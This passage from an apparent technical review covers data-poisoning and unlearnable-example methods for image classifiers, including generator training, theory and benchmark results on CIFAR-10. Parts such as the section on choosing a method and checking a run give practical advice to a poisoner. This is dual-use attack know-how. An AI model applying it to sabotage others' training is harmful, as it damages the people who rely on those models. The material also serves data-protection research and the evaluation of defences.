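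The conjecture agrees with the simplified model in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, but doesn't fully explain an accuracy drop of only 2%. The PGD noise in that paper also lowered the loss on a frozen classifier trained on clean data, and it reduced the victim model's accuracy by more than thirty points. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* likewise treats such noise as effective against normally trained models. The generator may explain the difference. A trained classifier already has a loss near zero on most training images, so their gradients are tiny. PGD still takes full-sized steps on these images because it uses only the sign of the gradient, but the generator's update averages the gradients themselves, so these images contribute almost nothing to it.

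A trained surrogate is a problem only for some losses. In the targeted method of Fowl and colleagues, the noise adds real features that conflict with the image's label, so these features harm the model trained on the data.

The linear classifier from the previous section suggests why random weights work. The best noise against it depends only on the label and the weights, so random weights give each class a random pattern, and such patterns work well even without optimisation. A random deep network is not linear, so the best noise varies from image to image, but ShortcutGen may still produce roughly one arbitrary pattern per class.

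To do this without the label, the generator has to recognise the class of each image. A plot of its internal features for CIFAR-10 images shows a separate cluster for each class, which is consistent with this.

### Input augmentation and combined noise

van Vlijmen and colleagues had another reason for using random weights. A victim model also starts out with random weights, so noise that works on a random surrogate should take effect early in training. They cite Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, who trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with 25 kinds of noise. The sooner the training loss fell below 0.5, the lower the peak accuracy tended to be. That matters because a trainer can stop training at the peak.

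A random surrogate did not keep peak accuracy low. Van Vlijmen and colleagues found that models trained on the basic ShortcutGen noise ended at about 10% accuracy but had peaked at 61% in the fourth epoch, compared with a peak of 33% for DeepConfuse. They traced the high peak to data augmentation, the random changes that people usually make to images during training. A victim model stayed accurate in the early epochs only when it was trained with augmentation.

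They therefore applied augmentation to the perturbed images before passing them to the frozen surrogate:

$$\min_\psi\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'(\operatorname{Aug}(x+g_\psi(x));\theta_0),\,y\big).$$

With augmentation, the generator has to learn patterns that survive the changes. This reduced peak accuracy from 61% to 39% but raised final accuracy from 10% to 36%, so augmentation is a good choice only for a poisoner who expects the trainer to stop early.

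To get both benefits, van Vlijmen and colleagues trained one generator with augmentation and one without, then merged their noise by keeping the maximum value at each pixel. The merged noise stays within the budget because both inputs do. It gave the lowest final accuracy of their variants, 6.4%, though accuracy peaked at 41%. The poisoner has to train and run two generators to make it.

### What GUE's existence theorem covers

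GUE returns to the bi-level objective, which Liu and colleagues treat as a Stackelberg game. They prove that the poisoner has an optimal strategy, assuming that the losses are continuous and the classifier's weights are bounded. Both assumptions are easy to meet, because training on a computer never produces infinite weights.

The margin $\eta$ allows the trainer to stop slightly short of the best fit. The proof also uses it to ensure that some set of perturbations does the maximum damage. If the trainer always found the exact minimum, a tiny change in the noise could make the best weights jump to a quite different solution, and the damage might then approach a limit that no single set of perturbations reaches.

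The theorem does not establish how low the victim model's accuracy will be at equilibrium, and there may be several optimal strategies. It concerns the best perturbations within the budget, which a particular generator network may be unable to produce. Liu and colleagues also describe the equilibrium as the most powerful possible attack, giving the victim model the lowest possible test accuracy, but they show this only for losses that track classification errors directly, and GUE trains with a different loss.

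### A loss with an upper limit

The natural measure of damage is the cross-entropy loss on clean images, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero, so when the poisoner tries to maximise it, the optimisation has no maximum to converge to.

Liu and colleagues replace it with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}}=-\max_{k\neq y}\big(-\log p_k\big)=\log\min_{k\neq y}p_k .$$

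This is the logarithm of the smallest probability that the classifier gives to any wrong class. It is highest when the correct class has zero probability and the wrong classes are equally likely. With $K$ classes, the maximum is $-\log(K-1)$, or $-2.197$ for CIFAR-10.

The two losses react differently to the classifier's predictions, as three examples with ten classes show:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Bounded loss |
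|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every class | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 for the correct class, 0.11 for each wrong one | 4.61 | −2.21 |
| 0.991 for one wrong class, 0.001 for each of the others | 6.91 | −6.91 |

Liu and colleagues call the bounded loss equivalent to cross-entropy, but they prove only that cross-entropy must be high when the bounded loss is close to its maximum. The last row shows that the reverse does not hold, since a confident mistake has a high cross-entropy but a bounded loss far below its maximum. GUE therefore steers the classifier away from the correct class without pushing it towards a particular wrong one, whereas DeepConfuse also rewards confident errors.

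### How GUE updates both networks

GUE uses BOME, a general method for bi-level problems that needs only first derivatives, introduced in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022). BOME replaces the requirement that the surrogate be fully trained with the condition that its training loss be no higher than the loss that further training would reach.

For each batch, Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

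1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for ten steps on the perturbed images. Call its weights $\theta^{(10)}$.
2. Compute the gap between the two losses, $\hat q=L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta)-L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta^{(10)})$. A large gap means that the surrogate still has much to learn from the perturbed images.
3. Update the surrogate to do worse on clean images, as measured by the bounded loss, and at the same time to reduce the gap.
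4. Update the generator to reduce the gap.

They repeat this for 50 epochs. In formulas, with $J(\theta)$ for the negative of the average bounded loss on clean images, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\big(\nabla J(\theta)+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\hat q\big),\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\,\lambda\,\nabla_\psi\hat q .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight both updates give to reducing the gap. The method recalculates it at every step to be just large enough for the gap to shrink at a minimum rate.

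BOME treats $\theta^{(10)}$ as a constant when computing gradients, so the poisoner does not have to differentiate through the ten training steps. DeepConfuse does differentiate through its practice step, which requires taking the gradient of a gradient.

The clean loss does not appear in the generator's update. The generator receives its signal through

$$\nabla_\psi\hat q=\nabla_\psi L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta)-\nabla_\psi L_{\text{pert}}(\psi,\theta^{(10)}).$$

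The surrogate $\theta$ is trained to do badly on clean images, while the copy has just had ten steps of ordinary training. The generator lowers the surrogate's training loss and raises the copy's. It therefore learns to produce noise that a classifier can fit while failing on clean images, and that removes the advantage of learning anything else.

### Why cross-entropy diverged

Liu and colleagues ran the same algorithm with cross-entropy as the measure of damage, but training was stable only with the bounded loss. With cross-entropy, the gradient on clean images was about a hundred times larger, and it diverged. Even when they limited its length to 10, the training loss on perturbed images did not converge.

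The formula for $\lambda$ suggests why. Leaving out the generator's share of the gradient, it is

$$\lambda=\max\left(\rho-\frac{\nabla J\cdot\nabla\hat q}{\|\nabla\hat q\|^2},\;0\right),$$

where $\rho$ is 1.5 in GUE. Suppose the surrogate has two weights, with $\nabla J=(1,\,0)$ and $\nabla\hat q=(-0.5,\,0.5)$, so that harming clean accuracy conflicts with fitting the perturbed images. Then $\lambda=2.5$ and the update direction is $(-0.25,\,1.25)$, with a length of about 1.3.

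If the clean gradient is a hundred times larger, $\lambda$ rises to 101.5 and the direction becomes $(49.25,\,50.75)$, with a length of about 71. Under a linear approximation of the loss, this step reduces the gap by the same small amount as before, because the effects of its two large components almost cancel. The approximation is unlikely to hold over a step more than fifty times longer. Limiting the clean gradient to a length of 10 still gives a step of about 7. The generator's update also includes $\lambda$, so it grows along with the surrogate's.

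The theory behind BOME does not fully support the convergence guarantee that Liu and colleagues claim for their loss. Ye and colleagues prove convergence towards stationary points, where small changes bring no further improvement but which may not be the best solution. Their theorem for problems with a single inner minimum also assumes smooth functions whose values and gradients stay within fixed limits. The loss in GUE is bounded above but not below, since it falls without limit as the probability of any wrong class approaches zero. The trainer's loss is still cross-entropy, which has no upper bound. The stable training curves are better evidence for GUE's loss than the theorem is.

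The poisoner can also use the same algorithm to prepare for a trainer who uses adversarial training, by replacing the trainer's loss with an adversarial one. However, Liu and colleagues found that the algorithm converges poorly when the trainer's own perturbations are large.

### Later ways of training a generator

More recent methods keep the encoder-decoder or a similar generator but change what it learns. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025) trains one generator in alternation with several surrogate models, each for a different vision task, so that models trained on the images fail at more tasks than classification. It follows the same reasoning as error-minimising noise. In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, Li et al. (2025) tie the noise directly to the class labels to make it depend less on image content. They do this with contrastive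 learning, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart.

*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BAIT, which extends the one-step look-ahead of DeepConfuse to several steps. Its surrogate starts from pretrained weights, so it already recognises real features. The poisoner trains a copy of the surrogate for $N$ steps on images that carry the noise of their own class. The poisoner then adds the noise of another class, such as "ship", to an image of a bird and adjusts that noise until the copy classifies the bird as a ship. To succeed, the noise must outweigh the content of the image. The poisoner first uses the wrong classes that the surrogate scores as most likely for the image, then random ones, and finally the least likely.

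### Choosing a method and checking the run

ShortcutGen is the easiest of the three to build and takes the least compute to try. Van Vlijmen and colleagues trained it in about two hours, compared with ten days for DeepConfuse on the same graphics card. DeepConfuse is worth the extra training time mainly for someone who wants to choose the victim model's mistakes, since its published results include that variant. GUE suits a poisoner who wants low accuracy throughout training and can manage a more delicate optimisation, with separate learning rates for the generator, the surrogate and the surrogate's copy. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the victim model's accuracy was 13% with GUE, 23% with DeepConfuse and 24% with ShortcutGen, although they ran that comparison to test their own method.

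A DeepConfuse run fails when the generator and surrogate keep adjusting to each other's changes, which can happen if the implementation uses the updated generator to train the surrogate before the trial ends. This is fairly easy to notice because each trial trains a new surrogate from scratch on images with the current noise. The surrogate's accuracy on held-out clean images at the end of the trial is a direct estimate of how well the noise works. If that accuracy is still falling after many trials, the generator needs more trials.

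ShortcutGen can reach a low training loss and still produce noise that barely harms the victim model. This happens with a well-trained surrogate, where the loss is low almost from the start. The poisoner should check that the surrogate has random weights and stays frozen, and then train a fresh model on the perturbed images with the usual augmentation. Both peak and final accuracy matter in this test, because input augmentation improves one at the expense of the other.

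During a GUE run, the surrogate's loss on perturbed images must fall and stay low. If it does not, the run is failing, because the surrogate no longer resembles a trained model and gives the generator a meaningless training signal. Confirming that the noise works requires training a new model normally on the perturbed images. Low clean accuracy in the surrogate does not prove this, because the algorithm pushes the surrogate to do badly on clean images whether or not the noise alone would have that effect.

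## Why a model learns the noise instead of the image

The usual explanation is that the noise acts as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from clean data. Shortcuts also occur naturally. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may fail to recognise a cow without grass behind it. The label is easier to predict from the poisoning noise than from the image, so the model fits the noise and learns little about what birds or trucks look like. It therefore classifies clean test images poorly.

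### Showing a classifier only the noise

Feng and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on images perturbed with DeepConfuse, then checking how often it predicted the correct label from the noise alone.

| Dataset | Noise from training images | Noise from test images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.62% | 95.15% | 0.25% |
| Two ImageNet classes | 88.87% | 93.00% | 54.2% |
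| CIFAR-10 | 78.57% | 72.98% | 28.77% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier did far better on the noise generated from test images than on the test images themselves, although its training data never included noise without an image. The generator had not trained on those test images and did not receive their labels, so the class information in the noise must have come from the images.

### How simple the noise is

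Yu and colleagues tested how hard the noise from several attacks is to classify. They labelled each perturbation with the class of its image and fitted a linear model, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. If such a model can classify every example correctly, the data are linearly separable.

The linear model reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and on noise from DeepConfuse, targeted adversarial poisoning and NTGA (a bi-level method based on a mathematical approximation of how networks train). It reached 91.5% on untargeted adversarial noise and 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the high scores, because a linear model has only about 31,000 weights for 50,000 images.

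The surrogates' activation function does not seem to explain the result. All the surrogates in these attacks used ReLU, which makes a network piecewise linear, but when Yu and colleagues replaced it with tanh in the surrogates for error-minimising and adversarial noise, the linear model still fitted at least 92.7% of the noise.

### Linearly separable noise

To find out whether separability is enough to make an attack work, Yu and colleagues built separable noise without a surrogate or any optimisation:

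1. Assign each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class.
3. Turn each coordinate of the point into a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels, join the patches and crop the result to the size of the image.
4. Scale the noise down and add it to the image.

The procedure uses the label but not the image, and it takes a few seconds on one processor core. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 13.54% clean test accuracy, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise. The noise budgets differ slightly, because Yu and colleagues limit the noise to a root-mean-square value of 6/255, so single pixels can exceed 8/255.

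The patches are essential for the poisoning to work. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate coordinate for every pixel, the noise was still built to be separable, but test accuracy stayed high. They trained with random crops and flips, and a crop can shift the image by a few pixels. After a one-pixel shift, seven-eighths of each 8-pixel patch still overlaps its old position, whereas a pattern of independent pixels no longer lines up with itself. Their claim that linear separability is sufficient therefore holds only if the pattern also survives the trainer's augmentation.

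### Autoregressive noise

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes another method that needs no surrogate. Each class has its own rule for computing a pixel's noise from the noise in neighbouring pixels. To generate noise for an image, the poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random values and slides a 3 by 3 window across the rest. At each position, the last value in the window becomes a weighted sum of the other eight. The poisoner then discards the random border and scales the noise to the budget. Each class has three sets of weights, one for each colour channel. A random search finds these weights, rejecting rules too similar to earlier ones.

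Every image gets different noise because the starting values differ, but all the noise in a class follows the same rule. A one-dimensional example shows why a network can detect this easily. Suppose the rule for one class makes each value the average of the previous two. Starting values of 4 and 0 give 4, 0, 2, 1, while 0 and 8 give 0, 8, 4, 6. The two sequences look unrelated, but a filter with weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) outputs zero everywhere on both. If another class used the rule "1.5 times the last value minus half the one before", 4 and 0 would give 4, 0, −2, −3, and the same filter would output 4 and 2.

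Convolutional networks consist of such filters, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could set the weights of a three-layer network by hand to classify the noise perfectly. The filter still outputs zero when the noise is weaker, which may explain why the poisoning works even with weak noise.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with root-mean-square noise of about 4.6/255 reached 11.75% accuracy, compared with 26.94% for error-minimising noise of the same overall size. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the noise budget, the accuracies rose to 14.28% and 48.07%. Error-minimising noise was designed for a per-pixel limit, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. The same ten sets of rules also lowered accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN and to 11.65% on STL-10, which has larger images.

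### Separability is not necessary

Autoregressive noise is also the main counterexample to the idea that an attack needs linearly separable noise. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues repeated the linear test on eleven perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023). The linear model's accuracy was 39.58% on autoregressive noise, lower than its 53.88% on clean images, while it reached at least 99.9% on nearly all the other versions.

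This rules out linear separability as a general explanation, but not a broader version of the shortcut account, in which the noise has to be simple for the network that trains on it. A rule linking neighbouring pixels is simple for a convolutional network, even though a weighted sum of pixel values can't detect it.

The trainer also sees the noise only as part of the image. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear network can fit the perturbed images themselves, and reports a best linear fit of 46.53% on clean CIFAR-10. In tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a linear model fitted 100% of the images with sample-wise error-minimising noise, but only 62.40% of those with targeted adversarial noise. The adversarial noise still did more damage, reducing a ResNet-18 to 7.96% accuracy, compared with 24.56% for the error-minimising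 noise.

### What the model still learns

If the model learned only the noise, its internal features would be useless for clean images. To check this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of training on perturbed images. They froze each saved network except its last layer, which turns features into class scores, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. The table shows the best accuracy from any epoch.

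| Training images | Clean accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 34.09% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 39.56% |
| Linearly separable noise | 43.31% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79% |
| Targeted adversarial noise | 69.99% |

A network trained on images with error-minimising noise learned features little better than those of an untrained network, as the shortcut account predicts. The other results fit that account less well. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, the network learned useful features in the first few epochs and lost them later, so it doesn't always learn the noise first. With targeted adversarial noise, which contains real features of other classes, the network's features kept improving throughout training, though it connected them to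 the wrong labels.

These figures measure what the network has learned, but they don't give a trainer a good way to overcome the noise, because a trainer with 5,000 clean images could train on those alone. In the autoregressive experiments, a ResNet-18 trained only on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 81.01% accuracy. The results matter more to an owner who wants to keep a company from learning anything from the images, because low test accuracy doesn't show that the noise has prevented this. None of the eleven datasets used noise from a generator, so it is unclear how DeepConfuse or GUE would compare with them.

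### The mutual-information account

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem for the linear explanation. Linear classifiers trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images still classify over 30% of clean images correctly, while the accuracy of deep networks can fall to 10%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear classifier trained on clean images reaches only 39.13%, so its accuracy has less room to fall. It still suggests that the damage depends on how the deeper layers process the noise.

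Zhu and colleagues propose that effective noise reduces the mutual information between the features of clean images, $Z=g(X)$, and those of their perturbed versions, $Z'=g(X')$. Here $g$ is the network without its last layer. Mutual information,

$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right],$$

measures how much one set of features reveals about the other. If a feature had two equally likely values and always agreed between the clean and perturbed image, the mutual information would be 0.69. If the two were unrelated, it would be zero.

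Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions. For each class separately, Zhu and colleagues project the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimate the mutual information for each pair, and average the results. The estimate was 0.712 for clean training, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise and 0.590 for GUE. Three other estimators showed similar trends.

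Across attacks, the drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy, compared with 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise. However, the first correlation includes random noise, which barely changes mutual information or accuracy, and the second leaves it out. Recalculating the first correlation from the published values without random noise gives 0.70. Leaving out the paper's own method as well gives 0.57 over eight attacks, which is still a better match than separability but far from a complete explanation.

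### What the theory assumes

To turn this into an attack, Zhu and colleagues assume that the perturbed features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_Y$. Their proof starts from

$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}_Y\big[H(Z'|Y)\big]-H(Z'|Z),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a Gaussian, the first term shrinks as the features of a class move closer together. They treat the second term as a constant and conclude that tighter classes mean lower mutual information.

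The second term, $H(Z'|Z)$, is not constant in general. For example, halving every perturbed feature makes each class tighter but loses no information, so the mutual information stays the same and $H(Z'|Z)$ must fall along with the first term. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not prove that the method lowers mutual information.

A separate theorem connects mutual information to clean test error. It assumes that clean features are Gaussian within each class, that the noise adds a Gaussian shift to them, and that two other technical conditions hold. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. Lower mutual information raises that limit, which makes a higher error possible but doesn't guarantee it.

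### How MI-UE works and what it achieves

MI-UE (Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples) keeps the loop of error-minimising noise but optimises the noise for a different objective. Its PGD steps adjust the noise to make the surrogate's features more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes.

In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on MI-UE images reached an accuracy of 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on the 100-class ImageNet subset, all about equal to guessing. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 24.17% with error-minimising noise and 12.04% with GUE. With half the usual budget, MI-UE held accuracy to 10.49%. MI-UE was much less effective without the similarity part of its loss, and accuracy rose to 51.65%.

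Adding a penalty on estimated mutual information to existing attacks gives better evidence for the account than the correlation does, because it changes that quantity directly and not just the choice of attack. With the penalty, accuracy under error-minimising noise fell from 24.17% to 15.62%, and the estimated mutual information fell too.

MI-UE is consistent with the shortcut account, since a linear model fits 99.89% of its noise, which makes the noise a simple shortcut. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process, in which the noise supplies an easy signal and the network's features then lose the differences between images of the same class.

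### What this means for a generator

The surrogate-free methods use the label to choose the pattern, while a generator must infer the class from the image. If a generator mistakes a cat for a dog, it adds dog noise to an image labelled "cat", so the shortcut points to the wrong class. A few such mistakes may not matter, because the noise still predicts most labels. The DeepConfuse noise from unseen CIFAR-10 images revealed the class 72.98% of the time, not far below the 77.28% that Feng and colleagues got from a small classifier trained on clean images.

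Generating linearly separable noise from images is demanding. If the generator were linear, applying a linear model to its noise would be equivalent to applying one to the image, which could fit only about half of the CIFAR-10 labels. The generator needs nonlinear layers to turn classes that a linear model can't separate into noise that it can. DeepConfuse and GUE both do this on their training images. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear model fitted 98.92% of GUE's noise.

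On the mutual-information account, the generator should recognise the class and also produce noise that makes images of the same class look alike to the network. To do this, it has to ignore differences in pose, colour and background between its inputs. ShortcutGen's random classifier encourages arbitrary class patterns but doesn't directly reward this similarity. The MI-UE loss does, and it needs labels only to group the images while the noise is being optimised. A poisoner could in principle use this loss to train a generator that then works without labels, though Zhu and colleagues optimise the noise image by image.

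## How to measure the damage, and the head-to-head results

The victim model's clean test accuracy depends on the training procedure as well as the noise, so results for the same method can differ widely between papers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after poisoning with DeepConfuse has ranged from 13% to 29%.

### What a fair test keeps the same

A fair comparison uses the same budget, victim architecture, data augmentation and training schedule for every method. Papers often differ on at least one of these. Huang and colleagues, for example, used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 16/255 on ImageNet, so their ImageNet results are not comparable with results at 8/255.

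The noise budget matters most when it is small. In the autoregressive experiments, halving it raised accuracy under error-minimising noise by more than 20 points. Doubling the usual budget has little effect on an ordinary trainer. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested nine attacks under the same training settings. Doubling the budget for error-minimising noise to 16/255 lowered accuracy from 20.78% to 18.74%. With the noise of Fu and colleagues, doubling the budget raised accuracy slightly.

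Training schedules vary more than budgets do. These are the settings that four groups used for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| | Initial learning rate | Epochs | Accuracy after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.025 | 60 | 94.95% |
| van Vlijmen and colleagues | not stated | 60 | 94.09% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.01 | 100 | 92.36% |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.1 | 200 or 50 | 94.32% |

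Qin and colleagues give 200 training epochs in their main text and 50 in an appendix. They halve the learning rate every 100 epochs, so a 50-epoch run would end before the first reduction.

A fair test also needs repeated runs. Van Vlijmen and colleagues averaged five runs, and final accuracy under ShortcutGen without augmentation varied by about 2.5 points either way. Liu and colleagues report one figure per method, with DeepConfuse beating ShortcutGen by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, which is too little to rank the two. Ideally, the poisoner would retrain both the generator and the victim model for each run, since either could turn out unusually well or badly.

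### Final and peak accuracy

A trainer who suspects nothing trains to the end and gets the final accuracy. A trainer who can recognise the best epoch and stop there gets the peak accuracy. Van Vlijmen and colleagues measured both for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy | Epoch of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.09% | 94.17% | 58 |
| Error-minimising | at most 24.3% | 24.3% | 28 |
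| Targeted adversarial | 9.14% | 50.52% | 2 |
| DeepConfuse | 13.34% | 32.55% | 1 |
| ShortcutGen without augmentation | 10.45% | 60.96% | 4 |
| ShortcutGen with augmentation | 36.04% | 39.19% | 36 |
| ShortcutGen, both combined | 6.42% | 41.02% | 2 |

(The final figure for error-minimising noise is an upper limit, because final accuracy cannot exceed the peak.)

ShortcutGen without augmentation looks almost perfect if we measure only final accuracy, but a trainer who stops when accuracy peaks gains about 50 points. With augmentation, stopping early gains only three points.

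The trainer needs clean validation images to find the peak. Held-out perturbed images would not help, because the model would classify them by their noise and appear to keep improving. Even 100 clean images are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 61% from 10%, because the standard error at 61% is about five percentage points.

Early stopping is therefore most useful to a trainer who has a few hundred clean images, too few to train a good model on alone.

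The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, DeepConfuse gives a lower final accuracy than sample-wise error-minimising noise (15.19% against 20.78%), but its peak accuracy is eight points higher in the table above. Its true peak may be higher still, because accuracy was already falling after the first epoch, and measuring once per epoch would miss an earlier peak.

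Liu and colleagues claim that GUE works throughout training, whereas accuracy peaks early under every rival attack. They show accuracy curves but do not give peak figures. The results for error-minimising noise do not fit this claim well. In the table, accuracy peaks late, at 24.3%, and Huang and colleagues found accuracy below 23% at every epoch.

### GUE against its rivals on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

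Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of error-minimising noise with all three generators, training a ResNet-18 on each set of perturbed images. The table gives each network's final accuracy on clean test images.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36% | 70.59% |
| Error-minimising | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 8.35% |
| Targeted adversarial | 20.28% | 15.40% |
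| DeepConfuse | 22.74% | 25.73% |
| ShortcutGen | 24.42% | 8.62% |

Error-minimising noise does best on both datasets, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used the sample-wise or the class-wise form. Their CIFAR-10 score of 10.16% suggests class-wise noise. Huang and colleagues got 19.93% with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, and Qin and colleagues, who used only sample-wise noise, got 20.78%. Liu and colleagues' score is far below both sample-wise results and equals the score of unoptimised class-wise patterns in *Better Safe Than Sorry*.

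The CIFAR-100 score is less conclusive. Huang and colleagues report 14.81% on that dataset for sample-wise noise and 3.95% for class-wise noise, which again points to class-wise noise. But Qin and colleagues reached 3.03% with sample-wise noise, so a score near 2% does not rule it out.

If the noise was class-wise, GUE lost to a method with an easier task, because GUE has to work without the label. GUE would probably have beaten sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, as it beat error-minimising noise in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

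GUE clearly leads the other generators on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it is only 0.27 points ahead of ShortcutGen, effectively a tie, and DeepConfuse does much worse than both. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they trained the other generators or which version of ShortcutGen they used.

Qin and colleagues did not test GUE or ShortcutGen, but their benchmark is useful because they did not design any of the nine attacks in it. On CIFAR-10, targeted adversarial poisoning reduced accuracy the most, to 6.27%, followed by autoregressive noise (11.74%) and linearly separable noise (13.06%). DeepConfuse and error-minimising noise were both less effective than these three methods, even though autoregressive and linearly separable noise need no surrogate.

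### Why DeepConfuse has four different scores

Four groups have published CIFAR-10 results for DeepConfuse, all at a budget of about 8/255:

| | Victim model | Trained on clean images | Trained on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | small classifier | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 92.36% | 22.74% |
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.32% | 15.19% |
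| van Vlijmen and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 94.09% | 13.34% |

The original score comes from a much weaker classifier, but that may not fully explain the difference. Van Vlijmen and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network that reached only 67.56% on clean images, and DeepConfuse reduced its accuracy to 16.66%. They list a ResNet-18 as the surrogate for that test, whereas Feng and colleagues used a small surrogate, which may account for some of the difference.

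The gap between 13.34% and 22.74% needs another explanation, because both victim models are ResNet-18s. Targeted adversarial noise left 20.28% accuracy in the tests by Liu and colleagues and 9.14% in those by van Vlijmen and colleagues. For ShortcutGen, the figures were 24.42% and, without augmentation, 10.45%. Accuracy was therefore 9 to 14 points higher in Liu and colleagues' tests for all three methods. A shared cause, such as their low learning rate, is more likely than separate mistakes in reproducing each method.

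GUE's 13.25% and DeepConfuse's 13.34% come from different training settings, so they don't show that the two methods are equally effective. The settings used for GUE seem to have made its rivals look weak, and under them GUE was more than nine points ahead of DeepConfuse. The comparison still needs repeating under other settings, because Liu and colleagues may have tuned GUE to their own.

### When some of the training data stays clean

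In the comparisons above, the poisoner perturbs every training image. Outside the laboratory, a trainer usually also has clean images from other sources. The 80% mixture that Huang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was one of four, each with a control model trained on the clean images alone. These are the results for sample-wise noise:

| Share of images perturbed | Clean images alone | Clean and perturbed together | Gain from the perturbed images |
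|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 0.63 points |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 0.54 points |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 2.13 points |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 2.55 points |

Without noise, the 40,000 images in the last row would have added 10.65 points instead of 2.55, so the noise removed about three-quarters of the gain. The gains in the first two rows are too small to interpret from single runs.

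An attacker who wants to damage someone else's model would have done more harm by deleting the 40,000 images than by perturbing them. The attacker has to control almost the entire training set, because most of the collapse happens as the poisoned share rises from 80% to 100%.

For owners who want to protect their own data, the useful comparison is between publishing perturbed images and publishing none. By that standard the noise works fairly well, but its effect on the trained model depends on how many clean images other people contribute to the class. A model will still recognise birds if one person perturbs a few bird photos and thousands of clean ones remain. But if the class is a single person's face and that person perturbs every photo, the model has no clean images of that face to learn from.

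Qin and colleagues also tested mixtures with 20% to 80% of the images perturbed and conclude that perturbing only a small share mostly cancels the effect. That is true of the effect on the model, but their plots do not include a model trained on the clean images alone, so they cannot show whether the perturbed images contributed anything.

Several owners might each use different noise. Huang and colleagues simulated this by making two sets of class-wise patterns and giving each image one of them at random. Accuracy rose from 16.42% to 25.41%, so uncoordinated noise still worked, though less well.

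The share of perturbed data also matters in face verification. When Huang and colleagues perturbed the images of only 50 people, verification still worked. They cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough to train a good model of facial features. A common measure of verification is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. This area fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321 when they perturbed the entire face dataset.

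Liu and colleagues present their generator as a remedy for dilution because an owner can use it to quickly perturb new images as they arrive. This helps with images the owner controls but does nothing about clean images from other people.

### Noise that makes the classes overlap

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) set out to make noise that still does harm when half the data is clean, in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. It is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. Their method moves images towards other classes, whereas error-minimising noise makes the classes easier to separate.

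To estimate the Bayes error from a finite dataset, Zhang and colleagues let the other images vote on the class of each image, with more weight for similar ones:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}s(x_j,x_i)},\qquad
\hat\beta=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_c \hat p(c\mid x_i).$$

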